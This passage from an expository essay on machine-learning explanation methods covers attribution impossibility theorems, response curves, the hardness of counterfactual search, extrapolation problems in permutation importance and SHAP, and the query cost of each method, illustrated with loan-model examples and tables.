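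This reassurance depends on the function being smooth. The maximum of two inputs has a crease where they are equal. At (1, 1), lowering both inputs by 0.1 lowers the output by the same amount, but lowering only one leaves it unchanged. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined at such creases, and a decision tree's output jumps from one value to another. In these models, the effects of separate changes may not add up to the effect of making them together, even when the changes are small.

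### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

Shapley values gave credit to both inputs of "1 OR 1", but as the loan applicant's debt showed, they can't be used to predict the effect of changing one input. OR and the function ½ + (x₁ + x₂)/4 both output 1 at (1, 1), and both have an average output of 3/4. Each input therefore gets a Shapley value of 1/8 in both functions. Yet setting x₁ to 0 lowers the second function to 3/4 and leaves OR at 1, so someone who sees only the attributions can't know whether the output will change.

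Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over some reference cases:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the real one.

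The theorem also requires that features can vary continuously around the case and that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, whatever the model does near the case, the class includes models that do the same there and follow various straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal how the model behaves.

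Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution. They keep the model's curve unchanged near the case and tilt it farther from the case until the average over the reference cases gives the chosen attribution.

Three invented models that use only income show how this works. The applicant earns 40 thousand and the single reference case earns 60. Because of completeness, the attribution of income is the score at 40 minus the score at 60. Each model's score follows straight lines between these points:

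| Model | Score at 30 | Score at 40 | Score at 50 | Score at 60 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | +20 |

Raising income to 50 helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, though income has an attribution of zero in both. Under model C the attribution is positive, but the same raise does nothing and a larger one would hurt the applicant.

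To state the result exactly, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "a higher income raises the score near here" and "a higher income lowers it". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are calculated for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem is that

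specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no use of the attribution can guarantee a better result than the coin.

This result concerns what attributions can guarantee, and doesn't mean that they are wrong half the time on the models people actually train. A defender of SHAP could fairly object that nobody deploys a model built to defeat it. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of the attribution can disagree with the direction of the curve in more than a quarter of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could be used to determine if a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. Both methods performed close to random guessing in almost all of these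 tests.

Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the model's output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tables of data. This fits another of the paper's results, that the slope is reliable for small enough changes. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The experiments make it much harder to dismiss the theorem as a worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues compared the attributions with a response curve, which they used as the truth. To produce it, they made 20 copies of each case, moved one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy.

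### What repeated queries can settle

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to response curves, because the points on a response curve are the behaviour that the user wants to infer. One query shows whether this applicant would get the loan with an income of 50 and no other changes. An attribution takes many queries, mixes in the model's behaviour for other people, and may still not answer that question.

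A question about a whole range takes more work, since something might happen between two queries. Bilodeau and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit L on how much the output can change for each unit of change in the input. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output ever rises by at least ε as a feature moves through a range of width δ. If it does, it can't return to its original level within a distance of ε/L on either side of that point. There is then a stretch of width 2ε/L in which any query will reveal the change, and a random query hits it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). After n random queries, the chance of having found it is

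1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never raises a false alarm, because it reports an effect only if the output has actually moved.

In their example, L is 1, the feature can move by 5 per cent and an output change of 1 per cent counts. Each query then has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five are enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding the effect. When several features can change together, a query has to be close enough in every one of them at once, and its chance of success is 0.4 multiplied by itself once per feature. Evenly spaced values, as on an ordinary response curve, can even make detection certain. The following numbers come from the same assumptions:

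| Features that can change together | Random queries for a 90% chance | Evenly spaced queries for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 |
| 5 | 224 | 243 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 59,049 |

Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would require roughly 20,000 queries. The figures for random queries hold only if the effect isn't at the edge of the range, where random values are less likely to land close to it. Evenly spaced queries work there too.

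Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, however clever the method. A model can be flat everywhere except for a bump in one small cell of the input space, and an analyst who knows nothing else about the model has to query most of the cells to find it.

This is a strong argument for plain input variation when the question names a few features, a range, and the size of change that counts, but it doesn't help someone who asks in general what mattered. The assumption about L is also restrictive, because outsiders rarely know L and some models have no such limit. For example, a decision tree's output jumps, and so does any final decision that switches from rejection to approval, so there could in principle be a narrow band of approvals between two queries that both return "rejected".

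### How hard it is to find the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation is often presented as the smallest change that would have changed the decision. To confirm this, the analyst has to rule out every smaller change. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard this is for models with yes/no features, where the size of a change is the number of features it flips. They assume that the analyst can read the whole model, which a bank's customer can't do.

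For a linear model, the smallest change that reverses a decision is easy to find. Suppose a lender starts from 6 points, adds 3 for owning a home, subtracts 5 for a past default and 2 for a recent move, and approves anyone with at least zero. A homeowner who has just moved and never defaulted has 7 points. To find the fewest changes that would have lost them the loan, the analyst sorts the features by how many points each flip would remove. A default removes 5, which leaves 2 points, and not owning the home removes another 3, which leaves −1. The smallest change is therefore two features, and no other pair would lower the score as much.

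The smallest change that reverses the decision is also easy to find in a decision tree. The analyst marks the end of each branch with 0 if it gives the opposite decision and with infinity if it gives the same one, then works upwards. At each question, they compare the number on the branch that this applicant follows with one more than the number on the other branch, and keep the smaller. The number at the top is the size of the smallest change.

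Neural networks are much harder. Imagine a museum whose corridors meet at junctions, where a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest number of guards that can watch all the corridors. If four corridors form a square, the museum needs two guards, who must stand at opposite corners. Nobody knows a method that solves the problem quickly for every large museum, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

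Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any such map into a neural network with one yes/no feature per junction. The network outputs "yes" only if the chosen guards watch every corridor. If the input starts with no guards, the smallest change that flips the output adds the smallest set of guards that can watch every corridor. A fast method for finding smallest changes in all neural networks would therefore solve the museum problem, along with thousands of other problems proven equally hard, which computer scientists call NP-complete.

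The analyst could instead look for a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take. This is a better question for "1 OR 1", where either 1 is such a set. Barceló and colleagues classify these questions too:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
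| Does this set of features guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to read. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that, even for a linear model, it is hard to check whether fixing a given set of features settles the decision for every possible input.

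An analyst who can't read the model also has to consider how many queries a search takes. The obvious search tries changing each feature alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. With 100 yes/no features, this can take 166,750 queries if the smallest change that alters the decision involves three features. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presents a much better method for monotone models, in which raising a feature never pushes the decision in the wrong direction. The invented lender's model is monotone, since more income or less debt never hurts an applicant.

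Blanc and colleagues' method needs about S^(cΔ) · log d queries, where d is the number of features, Δ is the size of the smallest change and c is a constant. S is the largest number of features that could each flip the decision on their own for any one applicant, and is often far smaller than d. They also prove that no method can use substantially fewer queries in the worst case.

A separate proven limit applies to any search in which each new query differs from an earlier one by a single feature. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no features but uses only one. Changing one feature at a time may take nearly 1,000 queries to find it. Changing 500 at once shows which half contains it, and repeatedly halving the remaining features finds it in about ten queries. So changing one feature at a time can be very slow when only a few features matter and nobody knows which.

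All of these hardness results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. Real models may be much easier to analyze, and *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) evaluates questions about trees in practice with SAT solvers, programs that often solve large logical puzzles despite their theoretical difficulty. Checking a proposed change is easy even for a neural network, because it takes one query. A lender can therefore easily prove to a rejected applicant that a particular change would have been enough, but may be unable to prove that nothing smaller would have worked.

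## Simulations in which the right answer is known

Suppose a 22-year-old with three years in the same job applies for a loan. An analyst draws the response curve for years in the job, using 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 50. If nobody starts work before 16, a 22-year-old can have at most six years in a job, so 88 of the 101 scores the model returns are for applicants who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in the job.

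No real applicant resembles this person, so the score depends on how the learning algorithm happened to fill a gap in its data. It is hard to tell whether such scores make an explanation wrong, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real lender's model. Researchers therefore write down a rule, generate cases that follow it, train a model on those cases, and check whether the explanation matches the rule. These simulations test whether explanations fail for ordinary models trained in the usual way, whereas the impossibility theorems show that they can fail for some possible models.

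### Two features that move together

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, used this rule:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the noise is small, so the weights show how much each feature matters. The first five matter equally, x₆ doesn't matter, and x₁₀ matters most. The features are independent, except that in half of the tests x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together, as age and years in a job tend to do.

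Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases, trained a random forest and a small neural network on them, and repeated this many times with new data. They then computed permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get:

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

L is the size of the error, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. For a linear model with weights β, the expected result is

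VIⱼ = 2βⱼ² · Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average. The importance of x₁₀ should therefore be about 2.25 times that of x₁, whether or not any features are correlated.

When all the features were independent, the forests, the networks and a linear model all ranked them correctly. With the correlation, the linear model still ranked them correctly, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same weight. The forests and networks often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, which has a larger weight.

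In another test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the amount of data. With few cases, even a weak correlation made the two features look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak, but only partly when it was strong, and the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

Partial dependence was misleading too. A forest predicts by averaging similar cases, which flattens its curves near the ends of a feature's range. The correlation reduced this flattening for x₁, so its curve looked steeper than those of features with the same weight. The networks' curves varied much more from run to run when the features were correlated, and their response curves for single cases were far from the true straight lines.

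### Why forests and networks fail differently

Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation. If x₁ and x₂ move together, the data contain no cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, but shuffling creates many. Similarly, shuffling pregnancy status in medical data would test a model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They studied this with a simpler rule, y = x₁ + noise, in which a second feature x₂ has no effect but is strongly correlated with x₁. The 200 training cases lay along the diagonal of a square, from low values of both features to high values of both. The shuffled cases filled the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data.

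A decision tree splits the cases into groups by testing one feature at a time, and predicts the average outcome in each group. Every group must contain some real cases, so a group that covers the empty corner with high x₁ and low x₂ must also cover part of the square that has data. In some trees, this group includes cases where both features are high, and the prediction is about right. In other trees, it includes cases where both are low, and the prediction is far too small. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its prediction in the corner depends on x₂, and x₂ looks important although the rule does not use it.

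The networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that the networks' predictions differed more from one another the farther the inputs were from the diagonal. They suspect a cause similar to the one that makes a complicated polynomial swing wildly beyond the range of its data. When a network's output fluctuates in the empty corners, shuffling makes its predictions worse, so the shuffled feature looks more important than it is.

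An analyst could expose the networks' problem by training a few more networks and comparing them. This wouldn't work for the forests, because averaging 100 of them didn't remove the error.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the test with ten features and got the same result for forests but not for networks. In their networks, x₁ and x₂ had about the same importance as when the features were independent. The networks explained about 99 per cent of the variation in new data, compared with 85 per cent for the forests. A network that has learned a straight-line rule this well may continue the line into the empty corners, though Borgonovo and colleagues don't test that explanation.

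Borgonovo and colleagues also tested three models of Boston house prices, and there the forest was the least affected, so forests are not always the riskier choice. The most affected was a linear regression with added interaction terms, even though it was the most accurate of the three on new data. The importance of ZN, a measure of how much land is zoned for large plots, was about 220 with free shuffling but 0.72 when only realistic combinations of features were allowed.

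SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For one house with a market value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000, it gave the property-tax rate a share of $448,000. To calculate this, SHAP had run the model on altered versions of the house, and for one of them the model predicted a price of about −$1 million. This error is obvious even without knowing the true rule for house prices, but a less absurd one could easily go unnoticed.

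### Marking where the data are

Extrapolated predictions aren't always wrong. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from

Y = 10·X₁² + [X₂ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if X₂ is zero or more. Both features ranged from −1 to 1, but no case had positive values of both, so a quarter of the square was empty. They trained a random forest and drew a response curve for X₁ for each case. In the empty quarter the curves rose roughly in line with X₁², just as the rule would if it applied there.

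The forest's predictions were accurate this time, but the same kind of model predicted badly in the corners without data that Hooker and Mentch studied. An analyst with real data couldn't tell the two situations apart, because the response curve looks equally smooth and reliable in both.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each curve with a dot at the case's actual value. In their example, the curves for cases with a positive X₂ have dots only where X₁ is negative, so there is no data for the right half of those curves. They found a similar gap with a neural network that predicts the quality of white wine. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted quality fell and then rose again as the pH increased, but the rising part of the curves had no dots. They think the network had probably carried over a trend from stronger wines.

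The dots are easy to add, and every such plot should have them. They help much less when someone explains a single decision, because one applicant's curve has only one dot. The lender would need to add dots for similar applicants and decide who counts as similar. The danger of extrapolation also grows with the size of the change. Scholbeck and colleagues, whose forward marginal effects compare a case with an altered copy, warn that models tend to be unreliable where training data are sparse, and that a finite step makes this worse than a derivative does.

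### Are unrealistic inputs a fair test?

A model gives an output for every input, even an unrealistic one such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in the job. Some researchers therefore say that an explanation which uses such inputs is true to the model, while one that keeps to realistic inputs is true to the data. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, think this makes extrapolation seem much more legitimate than it is. They point out that models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, give different predictions where they extrapolate. They compare asking a model about such inputs to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology, since you may get an answer but it won't be useful.

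I think this disagreement between models can be used as an argument for either side. 

Suppose that everybody in a lender's data who belongs to a certain ethnic group lives in one postcode, and that nobody else lives there. One model rejects people from the postcode and another rejects people from the group:

| Applicant | Postcode model | Ethnicity model |
|---|---|---|
| In the group and the postcode | reject | reject |
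| In neither | approve | approve |
| In the group, other postcode (not in the data) | approve | reject |
| Not in the group, in the postcode (not in the data) | reject | approve |

The models are equally accurate and treat every applicant in the data identically, so an auditor can tell which of them uses ethnicity only by testing inputs unlike the data. This matters in practice because a member of the group may move to another postcode next year. Unlike someone who started work before birth, such a person could exist, even though the data contains no one like them.

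The same choice arises when calculating attributions. Suppose that half of all applicants live in the postcode, half belong to the group, and nine in ten have both features or neither. A model outputs 1 for anyone in the postcode and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 0.5. For an applicant with both features, the model outputs 1, and the attribution has to divide the 0.5 difference from the average between the two features.

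If the analyst combines values freely, learning that the applicant belongs to the group doesn't change the expected output, because the model ignores the group. The postcode therefore gets the whole 0.5. If the analyst uses only realistic combinations, learning about the group raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because most members live in the postcode. Shapley values average over both orders of learning the two features, so the group gets (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 and the postcode gets (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, which gives two-fifths of the credit to a feature the model never uses.

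An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses ethnicity needs the first answer. The second is more useful for finding out which groups tend to get high outputs, because it shows that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

This also changes what Hooker and Mentch's experiment means. They count the importance of x₂ as an error because the rule doesn't use x₂. But the forest does use it, and its output changes with x₂ in the empty corners, so the importance score describes the forest correctly even though it is wrong about the rule.

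Freiesleben and König accept that unrealistic inputs are useful for debugging and for checking robustness. A typing error could change the recorded age of a 52-year-old with 25 years in the job to 22, and a developer should know what the model would do. Unrealistic inputs are also useful for checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature. For most other purposes, Freiesleben and König are right to object to them. An applicant can't act on advice that requires an impossible combination of features, and anyone predicting the model's next decision will be predicting it for a real person.

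A developer can also build a model to look harmless under tests of this kind. This is a reason to gather more diverse evidence than one method provides, as Freiesleben and König advise.

### Keeping to realistic combinations

The most direct remedy is conditional sampling, which replaces a feature only with values that fit the rest of the case. For the 22-year-old, those values would be between zero and six years in the job. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, conditional sampling stopped the forests and networks from overrating x₁ and x₂.

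It also made both features look much less important than x₃, although all three have the same weight. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values for the true rule. The importance of x₁ is 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when x₁ and x₂ are correlated, since most of the information in x₁ is then also in x₂. The simulation therefore has two right answers, because x₁ matters as much as x₃ when importance is measured by weight in the rule, but about a fifth as much when it is measured by the information that only x₁ provides.

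Neither answer shows how much x₁ and x₂ matter together. For a linear model, if removing x₃ lowers accuracy by 1 unit, removing x₁ alone lowers it by about 0.2, and removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers it by about 3.8. An analyst who tested x₁ and x₂ separately might discard both and make the model much less accurate. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features together and retraining, as the most reliable check they know.

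Conditional sampling also requires knowing which combinations are realistic. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this because they had generated the data, which they admit is very rarely possible otherwise. Borgonovo and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Convert each feature to a scale on which its values follow a bell curve.
2. Predict the feature from all the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the cases and add them back.
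4. Convert the results to the original scale.

This came close to the correct values for the linear models and networks, and was less precise for the forests. But Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the method works if the features are related in a particular way, known as a Gaussian copula. The simulated data had exactly that form, which real data may not have. For the Boston regression, they also tried knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve the relationships among them. These gave ZN an importance of 54, 75 times the result of the four-step method. Both methods are supposed to produce realistic combinations of feature values, so at least one of them did poorly.

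### Retraining

An analyst can avoid testing a model on strange inputs by training another model without the feature and measuring how much accuracy drops. A variant shuffles the feature before training, so the new model has the same number of inputs but can't learn anything from that one. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, makes this point in its subtitle, "variable importance requires at least one more model".

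Hooker and Mentch tried the second variant on hourly bicycle rental data with 14 features. Ordinary permutation importance ranked temperature high, but retraining ranked it quite low. An analyst who kept only the top features from the ordinary ranking could have kept temperature and dropped the year, which might have made the next model worse. Temperature probably ranked low with retraining because other features, such as the season, carry much of the same information.

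Retraining the model without income avoids unrealistic inputs and helps the lender see whether it needs income data. But a rejected applicant wants to know how the existing model used income in their case, and a new model can't show that. Outsiders usually can't retrain the model anyway.

### Small steps

Accumulated local effects change an input only within a narrow interval around each case's real value. For the 22-year-old with three years in the job, time in the job might vary between two and four years, but never reach 25.

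Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores from such steps and tested them on Hooker and Mentch's rule. The first averages the squared changes in output across the intervals. Its values and ranking were far from the correct ones. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the feature, since narrower intervals produce smaller changes. The second score divides each change by the width of the interval. It gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if no features were correlated.

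Borgonovo and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming because they measure the information that only x₁ provides. But it is the right answer if judged by the weights in the rule. Neither result is much evidence about Apley and Zhu's curves, which show the shape of an effect and don't rank features.

Small steps can miss a threshold where the model's output jumps. Hooker and Mentch note that slopes measured at real cases can all be close to zero if no real case is near the threshold.

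### Warnings

A lender could also leave the explanation as it is and warn people when the model is extrapolating. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) proposes such a warning for every decision. It uses the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training case. If a new case lies outside the hull, a program finds the nearest point of the hull and reports how far the case is from that point and in which features they differ.

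This can catch problems that checking each feature alone would miss. In their example, a medical model was trained on patients aged 25 to 60, but the Hispanic patients were all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is outside the hull, although both the age and the ethnicity appear in the data. The test would also catch the 22-year-old with 25 years in the job, because no real worker has been in their job for longer than their age minus 16, and the same is true of any mixture of real workers.

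But the test can miss gaps inside the hull. In Goldstein and colleagues' example, the hull spans the gap between the occupied quarters and so covers half of the empty one. The test would not flag a case in that half, even though the forest's training data included nothing like it.

It can also warn too often. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that a considerable share of the test cases in several standard datasets lay outside the hull, even in one with 23 features and more than a million cases. They cite a finding that with more than 100 features, learning almost always amounts to extrapolation in this sense, so a warning would appear on nearly every decision and be useless. They acknowledge that a case outside the hull isn't necessarily unlike the training data, so they want the warning to include how far outside the case is.

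For a single decision, the most practical combination is probably a response curve that covers only plausible values and a warning where the data run out. Hooker and Mentch draw their curves roughly this way, with a solid line where the value fits the case's other features. They caution against averaging only the solid parts of many curves, because doing so would attribute one feature's effects to another.

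### Newer tests with invented data

Recent methods try to vary several features at once while staying near the case. Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods*, introduce one called MUCE. It moves the chosen feature in small steps, and at each step searches for changes in the other features that raise or lower the output most. By default in their experiments, no numerical feature moves by more than 5 per cent of its range. They also compute a stability score from the ordinary response curve within those limits:

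stability = 1 − (highest output − lowest output)

One simulation used 400 invented points with two features, where the positive cases formed a cross. One point near the edge of the cross had a stability of 1.00 for the first feature and 0.06 for the second. A small change in the second feature moved the predicted probability between about 0.1 and 0.9. Because the true shape was known, the cause could be identified. Increasing the feature took the point into a thinly populated area near the true boundary, where the model assigned the wrong class. Even a 5 per cent step can therefore move a point to where there is little data.

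These examples cover a few hand-picked points and don't settle how well MUCE handles extrapolation. For a test on real Californian housing data, Ruiz-España and colleagues removed every area with an extreme value in any feature, which cut the data from 20,640 areas to 9,490. They leave sparse regions to future work. The search can also miss interactions because it changes one additional feature at a time and continues only if the output improves. For example, it would find nothing for a product of three features at (0, 0, 0).

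*IMEX* (Massi, 2026) tests a method of the same name that removes features and records how much the prediction changes. In one invented dataset of shoppers, a rule makes spending on promotions depend on household size, number of purchases and total spending. A rival method, INVASE, got a perfect score for detecting total spending but missed the other two features. IMEX scored about 0.46 on each of the three, which Massi sees as recovering more of the structure.

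This is weak evidence. The comparison used 100 cases and one rival, the paper leaves out the formulas that generated the data, and it didn't test the part of IMEX that measures interactions. The answer key is also flawed, because it lists the features in the rule and not those the trained model uses. The three features are strongly correlated, so a model could predict quite well from total spending alone. If it did, INVASE's answer would correctly explain the model, but the test would mark it wrong.

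Freiesleben and König complain that research on explanations is full of benchmarks without a real right answer, and a known rule only partly solves this. If researchers write the model themselves instead of training one, as with the invented lender's formula, they know exactly what it does with every input. But a handwritten model lacks the accidental behaviour that a learning algorithm produces where it has no data, and that behaviour caused the errors in Hooker and Mentch's forests and networks.

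## Cost in queries, time and labour

Varying features together and drawing curves for many applicants can correct misleading explanations, but both require more queries than a single response curve. How long feature extrapolation takes depends on how many queries the analyst's question requires and how long the model takes to run each one.

### Counting queries

Suppose a lender's model has 20 features and the analyst tries 10 values of each. Plotting a response curve for every feature then takes a total of 20 × 10 = 200 queries for one applicant.

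Varying two features together takes 10 × 10 = 100 queries per pair. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so varying every pair takes 19,000 queries, and trying every combination of all 20 features takes 10²⁰. An analyst who has one particular change in mind for each feature needs only 211 queries to run the four-query interaction check on every pair: one for the real application, 20 for the separate changes and 190 for the joint ones.

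Describing the model's general behaviour usually takes more queries. Partial dependence tests every case at every value, so 1,000 past applicants require 200,000 queries. Accumulated local effects need only 40,000, because they test each case only at the two ends of the interval it falls in. Using narrower intervals doesn't raise this number.

Morris screening, a technique from sensitivity analysis, needs far fewer queries. The analyst starts from a random input and changes all 20 features one at a time, leaving each change in place. This takes 21 queries and is repeated from about 5 to 15 different starting points. A feature whose changes always have small effects probably matters little. If the effects vary a lot between starting points, the feature either interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect, but the method doesn't show which. Ten rounds take 210 queries, only slightly more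 than one applicant's response curves, so this is a good way to choose which features to examine more closely.

Variance-based indices measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each feature, alone and through interactions. For example, income might account for 70 per cent of the variation, debt for 20 per cent and the interaction between them for 10 per cent. The usual procedure draws two sets of N random inputs. For each feature, it then makes another set by copying that feature's values from the second set into the first. With N = 1,000 and 20 features, this produces 22 sets and takes 22,000 queries. The standard version assumes that the features vary independently, which is rarely true of loan applicants.

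Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features, and 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Comparing the applicant with one other person takes one query per subset, so averaging over 100 past applicants takes about 105 million queries.

Estimating Shapley values from a sample takes far fewer queries than computing them exactly. Changing one applicant into another, one feature at a time, in 100 random orders takes about 1,900 queries. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression to a sample of subsets and needs fewer queries for similar accuracy. They also show that a linear model with independent features needs no queries, because each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This calculation requires access to the weights.

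### From queries to time

The table converts these counts into time at three assumed speeds, with queries run one after another. A millisecond per query is plausible for a small model of tabular data, a second for a large language model, and an hour for a detailed physical simulation. In the table, p is the number of features, v the number of values, N the number of cases (or random inputs) and r the number of rounds.

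| Method | Queries | At 1 millisecond | At 1 second | At 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response curves for one case (p·v) | 200 | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes | 8 days |
| Morris screening, r = 10 (r·(p + 1)) | 210 | 0.2 seconds | 4 minutes | 9 days |
| Shapley values from 100 orders | 1,900 | 2 seconds | 32 minutes | 79 days |
| All pairs for one case | 19,000 | 19 seconds | 5 hours | 2 years |
| Variance-based indices, N = 1,000 (N·(p + 2)) | 22,000 | 22 seconds | 6 hours | 2.5 years |
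| Accumulated local effects, N = 1,000 (2·N·p) | 40,000 | 40 seconds | 11 hours | 5 years |
| Partial dependence, N = 1,000 (N·p·v) | 200,000 | 3 minutes | 2 days | 23 years |
| Exact Shapley values, one comparison (2ᵖ) | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 12 days | 120 years |
| Full grid (vᵖ) | 10²⁰ | 3 billion years | 3 trillion years | 11 quadrillion years |

The method is fast for a single decision by a small model, where even testing all the pairs takes less than half a minute. It is slow when each query takes a long time, so engineers with slow simulations often train a faster model to imitate the simulation and query that instead. The full grid requires too many queries to run, however fast each one is.

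Running queries in parallel shortens these times a lot. An analyst can choose all the points on a response curve in advance and send them to the model together. A search for the nearest approval is harder to speed up this way, because each step depends on the previous result.

Published timings for language models vary widely with the task. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reports that answering a question took about 18 GPU-seconds when the model read about 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), and 52 when it read a scientific paper. A GPU-second is one second of work by one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia A100. At 18 GPU-seconds each, 200 answers would take an hour of processor time.

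Queries take much less time when the answers are short and the model processes them in large batches. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They switched off parts of the model rather than changing its inputs. In each trial, the model answered 120 multiple-choice questions, 50 at a time, which took about 1.7 seconds, or 14 milliseconds per question. The 5,000 trials they needed still took about two and a half hours.

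Some questions need no new queries. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) reuse a model's existing predictions in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*. To see the effect of higher incomes, they give more weight to high earners in the data until the average income reaches a chosen level, then recalculate the average prediction. Among all the weightings that reach this level, they choose the one that changes the data least.

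They tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 10,000 images of 784 pixels each. Measuring the effect of every pixel on every digit took about 9 seconds on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-8550U processor. They report that LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, took about 7 hours to explain all the images of a seven, and SHAP took about 10 hours. But this compares one description of the network's general behaviour with explanations of roughly a thousand separate images. Each explanation took about half a minute, which is acceptable for someone who wants to explain one decision.

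Reweighting also measures something different from the effect of changing an applicant's income. It can attribute the effect of job tenure to income, as can an average over only the people who actually have a given income. A rejected applicant can't learn anything from it about their own application.

### Fewer or cheaper queries for language models

A language model's input can contain thousands of words, so researchers have looked for ways to explain an answer with fewer queries. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which sentences of a supplied text led the model to its answer. They remove a random selection of sentences, measure how likely the model is to produce the same answer without them, and repeat this 32 times or more. Then they fit a linear formula with one weight per sentence, using a technique that sets most of the weights to zero. In one example, 32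 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because the answer depended mainly on two of them.

Across three datasets and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. Using more runs, up to 256, gave better results, so stopping at 32 loses some accuracy. The linear formula also ignores interactions between sentences.

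Liu and colleagues still remove one sentence at a time but reduce the computation this takes. The exact method is slow for long texts, because doubling the number of sentences doubles both the number of runs and the length of each one. Their simplest speedup is to store the model's intermediate results. If only the thirtieth sentence is missing, the model doesn't have to process the first 29 again. In theory this halves the work without changing the scores, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast.

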